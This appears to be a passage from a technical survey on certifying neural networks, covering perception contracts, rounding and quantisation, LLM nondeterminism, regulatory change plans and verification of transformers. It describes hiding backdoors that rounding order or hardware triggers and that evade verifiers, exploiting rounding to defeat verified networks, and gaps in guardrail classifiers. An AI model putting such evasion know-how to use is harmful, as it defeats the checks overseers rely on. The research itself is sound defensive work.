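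Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, also computed the conditions under which a contract works. Their main example is an aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. A network finds certain points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. Two parameters describe the lighting, the brightness of the ambient light (between 0.2 and 1.2) and the angle of the sun.

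The program begins with all lighting conditions and fits a contract to sampled images. One regression gives the centre of each set in the contract, and a second makes the set just wide enough to contain a chosen share of the estimates. The program then computes the reachable set. If part of it leaves the corridor, the program splits the starting positions, removes lighting conditions in which the network performs badly, and fits a new contract. After 12 rounds, it had a region of lighting conditions for which the aircraft stays in the corridor under the contract.

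This region is the closest these studies come to a safe operating envelope, and its shape would have been hard to guess. It excludes most conditions with a brightness below 0.6, but includes some between 0.4 and 0.6 because the sun made up for the weak ambient light. At the same sun angles and a nearly normal brightness of about 1, glare hid the runway points, so the region excludes those conditions.

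For a second set of starting positions, the program found no safe region and returned a combination of positions and lighting in which the landing fails. The aircraft left the corridor in all 30 simulations of that combination. The researchers also studied a small drone that flies through a series of gates in fog and changing light.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance required | 90% | 70% |
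| Conformance in the fitted data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in new simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs inside the region | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs outside the region | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last two rows show that the regions separate good conditions from bad ones fairly well, but the safety theorem requires 100% conformance. The 30 landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 410 lay outside the contract, an average of nearly 14 per landing. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover a landing with even one such estimate. One of the 30 flights left the computed reachable set, although it stayed within the corridor. Even without the theorem, the 30 successful landings are evidence of safety, but they show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of landings would fail.

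The 90% figure has a weakness too, because Li and colleagues derive it from Hoeffding's inequality using the same 40,000 samples to which they fit the contract. As with a certified box of weights, the contract must be fixed before the samples are drawn for the inequality to apply. A simple regression on so many samples probably does not overfit much, and the higher conformance in the new runs suggests the same.

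### Acting on the worst state that fits the estimate

A contract starts from the true state, which a moving car doesn't know, so Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) reverse it in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Their program computes which true states could have produced the network's estimate and passes the most dangerous one to the controller. If the network estimates in fog that the car ahead is 30 m away, and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 m, the controller drives as if it were 22 m. They prove that this keeps the car safe, provided that the true state is always among the states considered.

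They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect information, the car completed all of them safely. With two standard networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, it collided or left the lane. With the correction, it completed 33 of those 45 safely (73%), and the correction made these trips only 2.8% longer on average.

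The program learned the sets of possible states from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. On new test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. Miao and colleagues examined the 12 failures and found that the true state had been missing from the set in each one.

However, missing states can't be the whole explanation. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another, and only 6 with the third, although the roads and the weather were the same. Perhaps each controller brings the car into different positions, where the camera records different images. The researchers searched for five kinds of weather in which the networks failed, so the 73% doesn't estimate how often the correction would help in ordinary driving.

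### Differences inside one class

All these methods depend on how well the error model matches the network. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that a confusion matrix can be too optimistic even if the test images are plentiful and representative, because it assigns the same error rates to every state in a class.

Suppose a braking system puts all obstacles between 20 and 30 m away in one class. The network detects 98% of those at 20 m and 82% of those at 30 m, and the rate falls steadily in between. On 10,000 images spread evenly across the class, it misses 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9.4% to 10.6%. But a car approaching an obstacle enters the class at 30 m, where the network misses 18%. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around 10%. TaxiNet's matrix may have the same problem, because its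 "straight" class includes headings up to almost 12° either side of the centre line.

Cleaveland and colleagues replace each probability with an interval that accounts for both the limited sample and the variation within the class. They estimate that variation with logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the detection rate. They prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability, meaning that the safety it predicts is no higher than the real system's. In two simulations of automatic braking, one with an artificial detector and one with the object detector YOLO11, their models were conservative, unlike simpler ones.

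### A separate model for each environment

Pooling data from different environments causes a similar error. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A matrix built from equal numbers of both would give an error rate of about 27%. If errors were independent, the probability of six wrong headings in a row would be 0.04%. But a single taxiing run is usually either all bright or all dark. If half the runs are dark, the probability is about 0.48%, eleven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the dark runs.

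Watson and colleagues therefore build one confusion matrix and one Markov chain for each environment. A *scenario* is an environment and a number of steps, such as 20 steps in bright light. For every starting state, the program computes the probability that the system fails during the scenario and the probability that it ends in each non-failure state. Multiplying these results gives the failure probability for a sequence of scenarios, such as bright light, then dark, then bright again.

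The calculation can also find the starting conditions that keep the failure probability within a given limit. Suppose a sequence fails 1% of the time from the centre line and 4% of the time from the left of it. The overall failure probability is then at most 2% as long as no more than a third of the runs start on the left. Further rules bound the failure probability when nobody knows the order of the environments in advance.

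An expert has to list the environments and supply images for each. This handles changes in lighting that the expert has foreseen, but the analysis has no matrix for an environment that nobody listed, as might happen with snow.

### Testing whether a new environment fits

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, ask how likely it is that an old model still describes the system in a new environment. Their guarantee includes the probability that the new environment fits the model and a lower bound on the probability that the system succeeds if it does.

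To obtain the first probability, they divide the states into tiles and collect the network's estimates in each. They use these estimates to compute an interval for every error rate, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of success for any error rates within the intervals. For the second, they collect data in the new environment. For each tile, they compute a probability distribution over the error rates that could have produced these data, and the share of it that lies within the old intervals. They use the median share over all tiles as the probability that the new environment fits the intervals.

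One test system was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy image. The researchers used 1,008 tiles and 100 images per tile. They proved that, from two starting states, the car reaches the goal within 200 steps with probability at least 0.9991. In both states, however, the car is already on the last slope, three or four steps from the goal and moving fast towards it, so these results leave out the difficult part of the task.

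For the mountain car, Peper and colleagues tested the fit only on new data with the same amount of image noise, and they plotted the result without giving numbers. They reported numbers for shifted conditions only for a simpler simulation without images, in which an agent moves to a point about 14 units away whose position it can only estimate. They created the distribution shift by adding a constant error to the estimates.

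| Condition | Data sets | Probability of a fit | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 0.65 to 0.78 | 100% |
| Shifted by 2.45 to 3 units | 10 | 0.0000 | 50.5% to 2.5% |

The method separates the two groups perfectly, but they were easy to tell apart. The researchers left out shifts of less than 2.45 units because they could not determine conclusively whether those environments still fitted the model. An operator would want a warning well before half of all runs fail, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would give one.

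The median can also overstate how well the model fits, since almost half of the tiles may fit much worse. Peper and colleagues chose it because tiles with little data gave very low values even in familiar conditions. But the guarantee requires the whole model to fit. If two tiles each fit with a probability of 0.7, independently, both fit with a probability of 0.49, and the simulation had 576 tiles. A median such as 0.7 is therefore not the probability that the guarantee holds, though a drop in it can warn that conditions have changed.

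The size of the tiles affects the first probability as well. In one comparison, halving their width raised the guaranteed probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same simulated system. A low bound may therefore be due more to a coarse model than to a dangerous system.

### Why nobody has proved conformance on all images

A proof would need a precise description of every image the camera could take in a given state. No such description exists for an ordinary taxiway or road, where dirt on the lens, reflections and other vehicles all change the image. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that proving anything mathematically about the sensor makes no sense, because nobody knows all the conditions that influence it. Some researchers have modelled a landing camera's geometry exactly and analysed that model together with the networks. Li and colleagues note that this gives strong guarantees,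 but that such a model takes expertise to build and fits only one application.

Even with a description of the images, the networks would be too large to verify. Li and colleagues say their landing and drone systems are well beyond what current network verification tools can handle, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of their assumption infeasible.

Faster tools would not solve the problem, because the statement to be proved is usually false. When the aircraft is heading straight, TaxiNet estimates a left heading in 30% of the test images. A contract can always be widened to include such errors, but the controller may then be unsafe for some of the estimates it allows. The landing study had to compromise between these two conditions, and used a contract that the network is allowed to violate one time in ten.

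Sampling can bound how often the network breaks a contract, but it cannot show that the network never breaks one. Most of the measured rates also come from simulators. The landing, drone and driving studies all used rendered images, so their figures of 98.6%, 93.6% and 91.2% do not include the errors a real camera would add.

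## What running or changing the network does to a certificate

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic. A computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the running program computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. *Quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer digits, makes the difference larger.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, as a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the exact answer lies halfway between two numbers it can store, and the standard rule rounds it back to 16,777,216. Therefore

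(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor divides this work among many parallel threads. The order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch.

Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. Interval propagation, for example, relies on activation functions that never decrease. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that its 32-bit version sometimes does. It gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. (ReLU is safe in this respect, because it involves no rounding.)

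### Verified networks that fail when they run

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to attack a verified network. They darkened a test image until a verifier could only just prove that no permitted change to it would alter the network's answer. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer. Tiny random changes to the resulting image were enough to flip the running network's answer, although the verifier had ruled this out. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so each needed its own search.

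A year later, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting rounding errors in the verifier's calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) adapted their construction so that the computer running the network, rather than the input, triggers the backdoor. One unit adds up fixed numbers whose total depends on the order or the precision of the additions, and an unexpected total changes the network's answers. One such network classified handwritten digits correctly 98.11% of the time on some computers and 0.11% on others. On one graphics processor, changing the batch size from ten images to one was enough to trigger the backdoor.

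Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and all eight missed both the backdoor that depends on precision and the best hidden of the three that depend on order. (None of the tested computers triggered that order-dependent backdoor, but another might.) They therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which requires the proof to cover every output the deployed program can produce.

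Many verifiers already use *outward rounding*, which rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. The range then certainly contains the exact answer, but it may not contain the program's answer. Take the sum

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216.

Adding from left to right, every step is exact, so the verifier's range is the single number 4. A processor that starts with 16,777,216 loses each 1 to rounding and ends with 0. If the verifier had also started there, outward rounding would have given a range from 0 to 8, which contains both answers. Interval propagation is practically sound if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rule as the deployed program. Szász and colleagues prove that it is not practically sound in general if the order is unknown or changes from run to run, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

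### Leaving room for rounding errors

An engineer can also keep the exact proof and require a margin large enough to cover the rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for certificates based on a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the winning class's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than L·ε, no input within a distance ε gets a different answer. For example, if L is 2 and ε is 0.3, the lead must be greater than 0.6. With a lead of 0.7, the certificate still holds if rounding reduces the lead by less than 0.1.

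Such certificates are already cautious, and for three ordinary image classifiers this was nearly enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray found false certificates only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the sizes normally used, 0.14 to 0.3, found none.

Tampering with a network can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate its certificates. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but it increases the rounding errors about a millionfold in 32-bit arithmetic. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a formally verified certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. An attack proved at least 24 of those certificates false. For a classifier of small photographs, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Rounding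 is therefore a greater concern for engineers who download a network from a stranger than for those who train their own.

Murray's own certifier requires the lead to exceed L·ε plus a bound on the rounding error. A second version also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure part of this error instead of assuming the worst case. The table gives the share of test images that each version both certifies and classifies correctly.

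| Test images | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The disadvantage is small except for the photographs, whose pixel values are very large compared with the permitted change. With 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier approves nothing.

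A margin of this kind can also cover changes in the order of addition, because the standard error bounds for a sum hold for any order. It still relies on the hardware rounding each operation in the standard way. Murray leaves fused operations and special low-precision chips to future work.

The most direct remedy is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 constants. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3%, and none in the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

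### Quantisation as a change of weights

Engineers often store weights as 8-bit integers to make a network smaller and faster. This updates nearly every weight, but a certified weight region may already cover the update. If the permitted values are a step q apart, rounding moves each weight by at most q/2, as Xu and Singh (2025) note in *Compression Aware Certified Training*. The rounded weights therefore stay inside a box-shaped region if every original weight is at least q/2 from both its lower and upper bounds.

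The earlier network had two weights, both trained to 1, and a box that allowed w₁ to range from 0.9 to 1.1 and w₂ from 0.8 to 1.2. Any rounding step up to 0.2 keeps both weights inside the box. A step of 0.4 rounds each weight to 0.8 or 1.2, which is outside the range for w₁. The output for the input 2 is then at most 2.88, still below the limit of 3, but the engineer needs a new proof because the box does not cover these weights.

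An engineer who has already chosen a step can round the weights and compare each one with its range. This check is especially worthwhile after an update, because projection often leaves weights on the edge of the box. The update in the earlier example ended with w₁ = 1.1. With a step of 0.08, it rounds to 1.12, which is outside the box. Rounding it down to 1.04 keeps the certificate valid.

Some boxes are wide enough to contain the rounded weights. For weights between −1 and 1, eight bits give a step of 1/128, so rounding moves no weight by more than about 0.004. The linear text classifier with 1,024 inputs tolerated changes of up to 0.01 in each weight for a text on which the correct class led by 0.64. That text keeps its class with eight or seven bits, but six bits allow changes of up to 0.016, which may be too much.

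Many quantised networks also round the values passed from one layer to the next. A weight box doesn't include this error, so the interval calculation has to widen each unit's range to allow for it. But sums of integers don't depend on the order of addition, provided that no total is too large to store. Jia and Rinard recommended quantised networks to avoid floating-point errors.

*Certified but Private* (2026) describes a system that lets a company prove cryptographically that a secret network has passed a robustness calculation. The calculation uses rounded numbers, and its bounds differed from the usual ones by only a few per cent. However, according to the paper, nobody has yet shown that passing the calculation guarantees that the quantised network is robust.

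### Training a network to survive rounding

Xu and Singh prepare networks for quantisation by training them against harmful changes to both the weights and the image. They then run a verifier on the quantised networks, so the figures below come from new proofs. Each figure is the share of test images for which the verifier proved that no permitted change to the image leads to a wrong answer.

| Test images | Training | Full precision | 8-bit |
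|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | For changes to the image | 93.40% | 15.23% |
| Digits | Also for changes to the weights | 92.89% | 92.01% |
| Photographs | For changes to the image | 35.13% | 1.12% |
| Photographs | Also for changes to the weights | 32.65% | 28.81% |

The method clearly helps, but the comparison may exaggerate how much. When Xu and Singh stored the first digit network in 16-bit floating point, its figure fell to 74.28%. This format normally changes a weight by at most 0.05%, which should hardly matter, so something else in the conversion may have harmed the ordinary networks.

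A *monotone operator equilibrium network* repeats the same calculation until its values stop changing. It is guaranteed to settle on one answer if a margin m, calculated from its weights, is positive. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) proves that the network keeps this guarantee after its weights are rounded if the change to the weight matrix, measured by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is smaller than m.

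The test network was a digit classifier with 100 units and m = 0.227. With three or four bits, the check failed and the network did not settle. With five bits, rounding changed the weights by 1.25 times m, so the check failed again, but the network did settle, after about 1,730 repetitions instead of 424. The check is sound but, as this case shows, not complete. With eight bits, the change was only 0.035. It could have been as large as 0.39, which is more than m, if all 10,000 weights had moved in the same direction as far as eight bits allow, so here too it is better to measure the rounded weights than to assume the worst case. The check guarantees that the network settles on an answer close to the original one, which may still be wrong.

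Another approach compares outputs instead of weights. *QEBVerif* (2022) computes a bound on how far the outputs of a network and its quantised version can differ over a set of inputs. If each class score changes by at most 0.1, any decision where the top score leads by a margin of more than 0.2 stays the same, because the top score can fall by 0.1 while another rises by 0.1. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) applies this kind of condition to automated decisions that come with advice on how to get a different result, such as approval for a loan. If the margin is too small, the quantised network could still reject someone who followed the advice.

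The number of bits can itself be the unknown. *CEG4N* (2022) describes a program that proposes the fewest bits for each layer and uses a verifier to check whether the quantised network is equivalent to the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds it to its conditions and proposes again. Like the search for the quadrotor's gains, this is a search for one feasible parameter value, and the proof covers only that choice of bits.

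An engineer can also test the quantised program statistically. *ProCerDCL* (2026) describes a test that runs the compiled network on random variations of an input and certifies that its answer rarely changes. In one experiment, simulated 8-bit quantisation changed the answers for 2 of 400 unmodified inputs, so those two got no certificate. A pass on any other input covers only random changes near that input, so it doesn't show that the quantised network agrees with the original everywhere.

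### Language models that answer differently each time

Rounding errors are easiest to notice in language models, because a model uses each *token* (a word or part of a word) it produces as input for the next. At a temperature of zero, the model chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size.

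Bfloat16 is a common 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. With it, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations. That is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems, but the length of the model's replies also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

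One pair of replies diverged after the model ranked two candidates for the next word differently. In the first reply, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

Users cannot easily prevent this. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers group requests from different users into batches whose size changes constantly, and that the order in which processors add numbers depends on the batch. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Higher temperatures don't avoid the problem, because rounding also changes the probabilities the model samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these changes were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 and 1.

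The safe operating envelope includes the hardware and the batch size. An engineer who checks 2,302 replies for forbidden text, all generated in large batches on one type of processor, has sampled only that configuration. The test should draw its configurations at random from those in use, or the engineer can remove the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes programs, including some from Thinking Machines Lab, that always add numbers in the same order and give identical replies whatever the batch. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which greatly reduces the differences but is not guaranteed to eliminate them.

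Proofs about greedy choice have the same weakness. SafeAdapt's certificate requires a safe action to be the most probable one, but the difference in probability can be as small as a rounding error. Requiring a small extra margin would solve this but make the box slightly smaller.

### Repairing a certificate when an obstacle appears

In all these cases the specification stays the same while the network changes. The opposite can also happen, for example when a rockfall blocks part of a mine where a robot works. In such cases, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, try to keep as much of the old proof as possible.

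Their proof is a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the system's state. Like the network V that Rickard and colleagues trained, B is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. From any safe state, the next value of B is at most λ times its current value, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if B is −0.4 and λ is 0.5, the next value is at most −0.2. B therefore never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle breaks the proof if B is zero or negative where the obstacle is.

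The program draws a box around the obstacle, keeps the old controller and certificate outside it, and looks for a new certificate inside. The certificate B is a neural network, and the program first tries changing only the weights of its last layer. The conditions are linear in these weights, so the problem is easy to solve on a grid of states. An added margin ensures that the conditions also hold between the grid points. If no suitable weights exist, the program also adjusts the controller inside the box, and if that fails, it retrains both the controller and the certificate there. Finally, it checks the steps that enter or leave the box, where the certificate changes.

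Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated systems. The table shows the times in seconds for the first three obstacles.

| System | First obstacle, full retraining | First obstacle, repair | Second, repair | Third, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14 |
| Benchmark B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 29 |
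| Pendulum | over 7,200 | 932 | 83 | 86 |

The repair succeeded for every obstacle. Lv and colleagues report that it was on average 17.3 times as fast as full retraining, but this figure matches the average of only the three cases above in which retraining finished, where the ratios ranged from 3.5 to 26. For the first obstacle, changing the last layer of the certificate was never enough, and the mountain car and the pendulum needed local retraining. The program could start each later repair from the certificate it had just repaired, and all but one of the later repairs in the table took less time than the first. After five obstacles, the controllers earned on average 16.2% less reward than the originals.

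The alternative is a shield, which checks every action and replaces dangerous ones. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, the shield took 573 s in total and 97% of the runs succeeded, while the repairs took 96 s and all runs succeeded. But a shield can act at once, whereas a robot that needs a minute for a repair has to stop or stay away from the obstacle until the repair is done. Repair therefore suits obstacles that stay in place for a long time. It also requires exact equations of motion and a perception system that reports the obstacle correctly, and the times above don't include detection.

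### Rules for changes planned in advance

Some regulators already let manufacturers get approval for future changes. In the United States, Congress created this option for medical devices in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first issued final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

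The FDA mainly asks for procedures and tests as evidence. The plan must describe how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain the network, and which performance criteria each new version must meet before release. A manufacturer could also require the new weights to lie inside a certified region. This would guarantee a minimum accuracy on the original task for every permitted update, but it wouldn't replace tests on data from, say, a new type of scanner.

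The European Union's AI Act of 2024 normally requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn in use does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires a detailed description of such changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

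A certified weight region fits the European wording fairly well, because the provider computes it before any update and it limits all later versions. However, neither set of rules requires a mathematical proof, and no study of weight regions reports that anyone has submitted such a region to a regulator. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues only suggest that these regions "may offer" safety evidence for this purpose. A provider who submitted one would have to compute it for the network as deployed, including its quantisation, and show that the examples used for the certificate represent the people or conditions the system will meet.

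## Whether the method can reach large language models

So far, certified weight regions cover only small networks or single layers, such as a linear layer on top of a language model. Certifying a region around the weights of the language model itself would require a proof about billions of numbers, which better software may eventually supply. It would also require a specification of what the model must not output, which somebody would still have to write.

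### How large a network verifiers can handle

Developers of network verifiers compare their programs in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network with fixed weights, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, either by a proof or by a counterexample. Four of the benchmarks show what makes a task hard:

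| Networks | Parameters | Input values that vary | Tasks | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Image generators, some of them transformers | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Classifiers of sentence embeddings | about 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |

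Language models are *transformers*, networks whose *attention* layers let each part of the input influence the others. The small vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model of moderate size, has over 100,000 times as many parameters as these vision transformers.

Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks. No other program contradicted it, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images for which an attack succeeds, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the main track.

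### Why attention loosens the bounds

An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose q comes from one word and k from another, and each lies between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and at most k, but a verifier based on linear bounds can pass only one upper bound to the next layer. If it always passes q, the bound is 1 when q = 1 and k = 0, although the product is 0.

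Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead use a mixture, here (1 − α)·q + α·k. This bound is valid for every α from 0 to 1, so an optimiser can choose α separately for each product. On sentiment classifiers with six layers, they certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. Each certificate covers changes to the numbers for one word, with the rest of the sentence fixed.

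Attention then turns the products, called scores, into weights that add up to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact worst case of this step when each score has its own range. K scores have 2^K combinations of extreme values, but only K + 1 of these can be the worst. For a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images with a certificate from 20.3% to 77.8%. For all ten digits, even with smaller changes to the image, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

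Researchers have proved much weaker statements about GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether an *attention head*, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers that represent a prompt change slightly. They tested two heads that earlier research had classified as detectors of repeated names. For changes of up to 0.0005, they could certify this stability on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other.

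They mostly certify changes of at most 0.002, and exchanging a word for its nearest neighbour changes the numbers at least 14 times as much, so such a certificate covers only one actual prompt. For a much smaller model, they also covered sets of five paraphrases, but only in the first layer. Their results for the whole of GPT-2 depend on a sampled estimate of one error term, doubled for safety, so they are not strictly proofs.

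*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) changes the model to make a proof possible. It replaces one GPT-2 mechanism, which handles quotation marks, with a short symbolic program, and verifies the mechanism on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that the result "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

### Bounds on replies instead of layers

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) runs the language model on one prompt instead of analysing its layers. It builds a tree of partial replies with their probabilities, extending the most probable ones first. Suppose the finished acceptable replies have a total probability of 90% and the finished forbidden ones have a total of 3%. The remaining 7% is unexplored, so the probability of a forbidden reply lies between 3% and 10%. In tests on five language models, this method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based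 verifier, and ran the models fewer times.

Such a tree could also support parameter synthesis for the temperature. The model's scores for the next word do not depend on the temperature, which enters only when a formula turns them into probabilities. Suppose a prompt has just two possible one-word replies, and the forbidden one has a score 2 lower than the other. Its probability at temperature T is

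1/(1 + e^(2/T)),

or about 12% at T = 1 and 1.8% at T = 0.5. It stays below 5% for every temperature up to about 0.679, which is a safe region for this prompt. The probability of a longer reply is a product of similar formulas, much like the probability of a path through a parametric Markov chain. Computing a whole range of temperatures in this way would extend the method of Wadhwa and colleagues, who bound one fixed distribution.

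Long replies are a problem for any such tree. If the most probable word at each step has probability 0.9, the most probable 100-word reply has a probability of about one in 38,000. Unless the program could judge most replies by their first few words, it would have to follow a huge number of them before the unexplored share of the probability became small. The result would also cover just one prompt, whereas the statistical tests of generation settings cover a population of prompts.

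### A specification for text

Wadhwa and colleagues assume there is an oracle, a procedure that returns yes if a reply is acceptable and no if it isn't. If the specification forbids passwords from a given list, the oracle can be written in a few lines of code. But there is no agreed formal definition over text for "never helps cause serious harm", partly because the harm happens outside the text. For example, a paragraph about which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed may protect one reader and help another poison someone.

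A certificate therefore has to use a substitute, typically a classifier's score, and the classifier's errors can make the certificate wrong. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a classifier with 12.6 million parameters that reads the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B. It missed 1.5% of the harmful cases in one collection of jailbreak attempts. In another collection, BeaverTails, it missed 18.6%, and 15.9% of its alarms were false. MD-Judge, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, did only slightly better on BeaverTails, with an F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, of 86.7%, compared with 82.7% for the small classifier.

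Correcting for a classifier's known miss rate fails once an engineer uses the same classifier to choose the model's weights. Without that step, if the classifier catches 81.4% of harmful replies and flags at most one reply in a thousand, the true rate should be at most about 1.2 in a thousand. Suppose instead that a model writes 100 harmful replies in 10,000, the classifier catches 81 of them, and the engineer adjusts the weights until the classifier flags nothing. The certificate then records no failures, but the other 19 harmful replies may all remain because nothing in the procedure acted on them.

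The classifiers that are easiest to verify may also be the least reliable. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that small classifiers of a model's internal state learn superficial patterns. Malicious prompts and harmless versions of them produced similar internal states, and the classifiers did poorly on unfamiliar data. Language models judged the same kinds of prompt much more accurately when asked directly, but they are far too large to verify.

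One way to get a proof for a large language model is to state the specification in terms of the model's internal state. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) draws boxes around the internal representations of harmful texts and checks whether a guardrail classifier flags every point in the boxes. This works even with Llama-3.1-8B because the proof covers only the classifier. Every classifier tested had "safety holes", which are parts of the harmful region that it failed to flag.

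The competition tests its sentence classifiers in a similar way. Each of the 1,080 tasks has a box around the embeddings of several rewordings of one sentence, for example a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The winner proved that 418 boxes contain no misclassified point and found such a point in the other 662. Each point is a list of 30 numbers that might not correspond to any sentence, so some of these failures may be impossible in practice. A new rewording can also lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

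### Random steps around an aligned model

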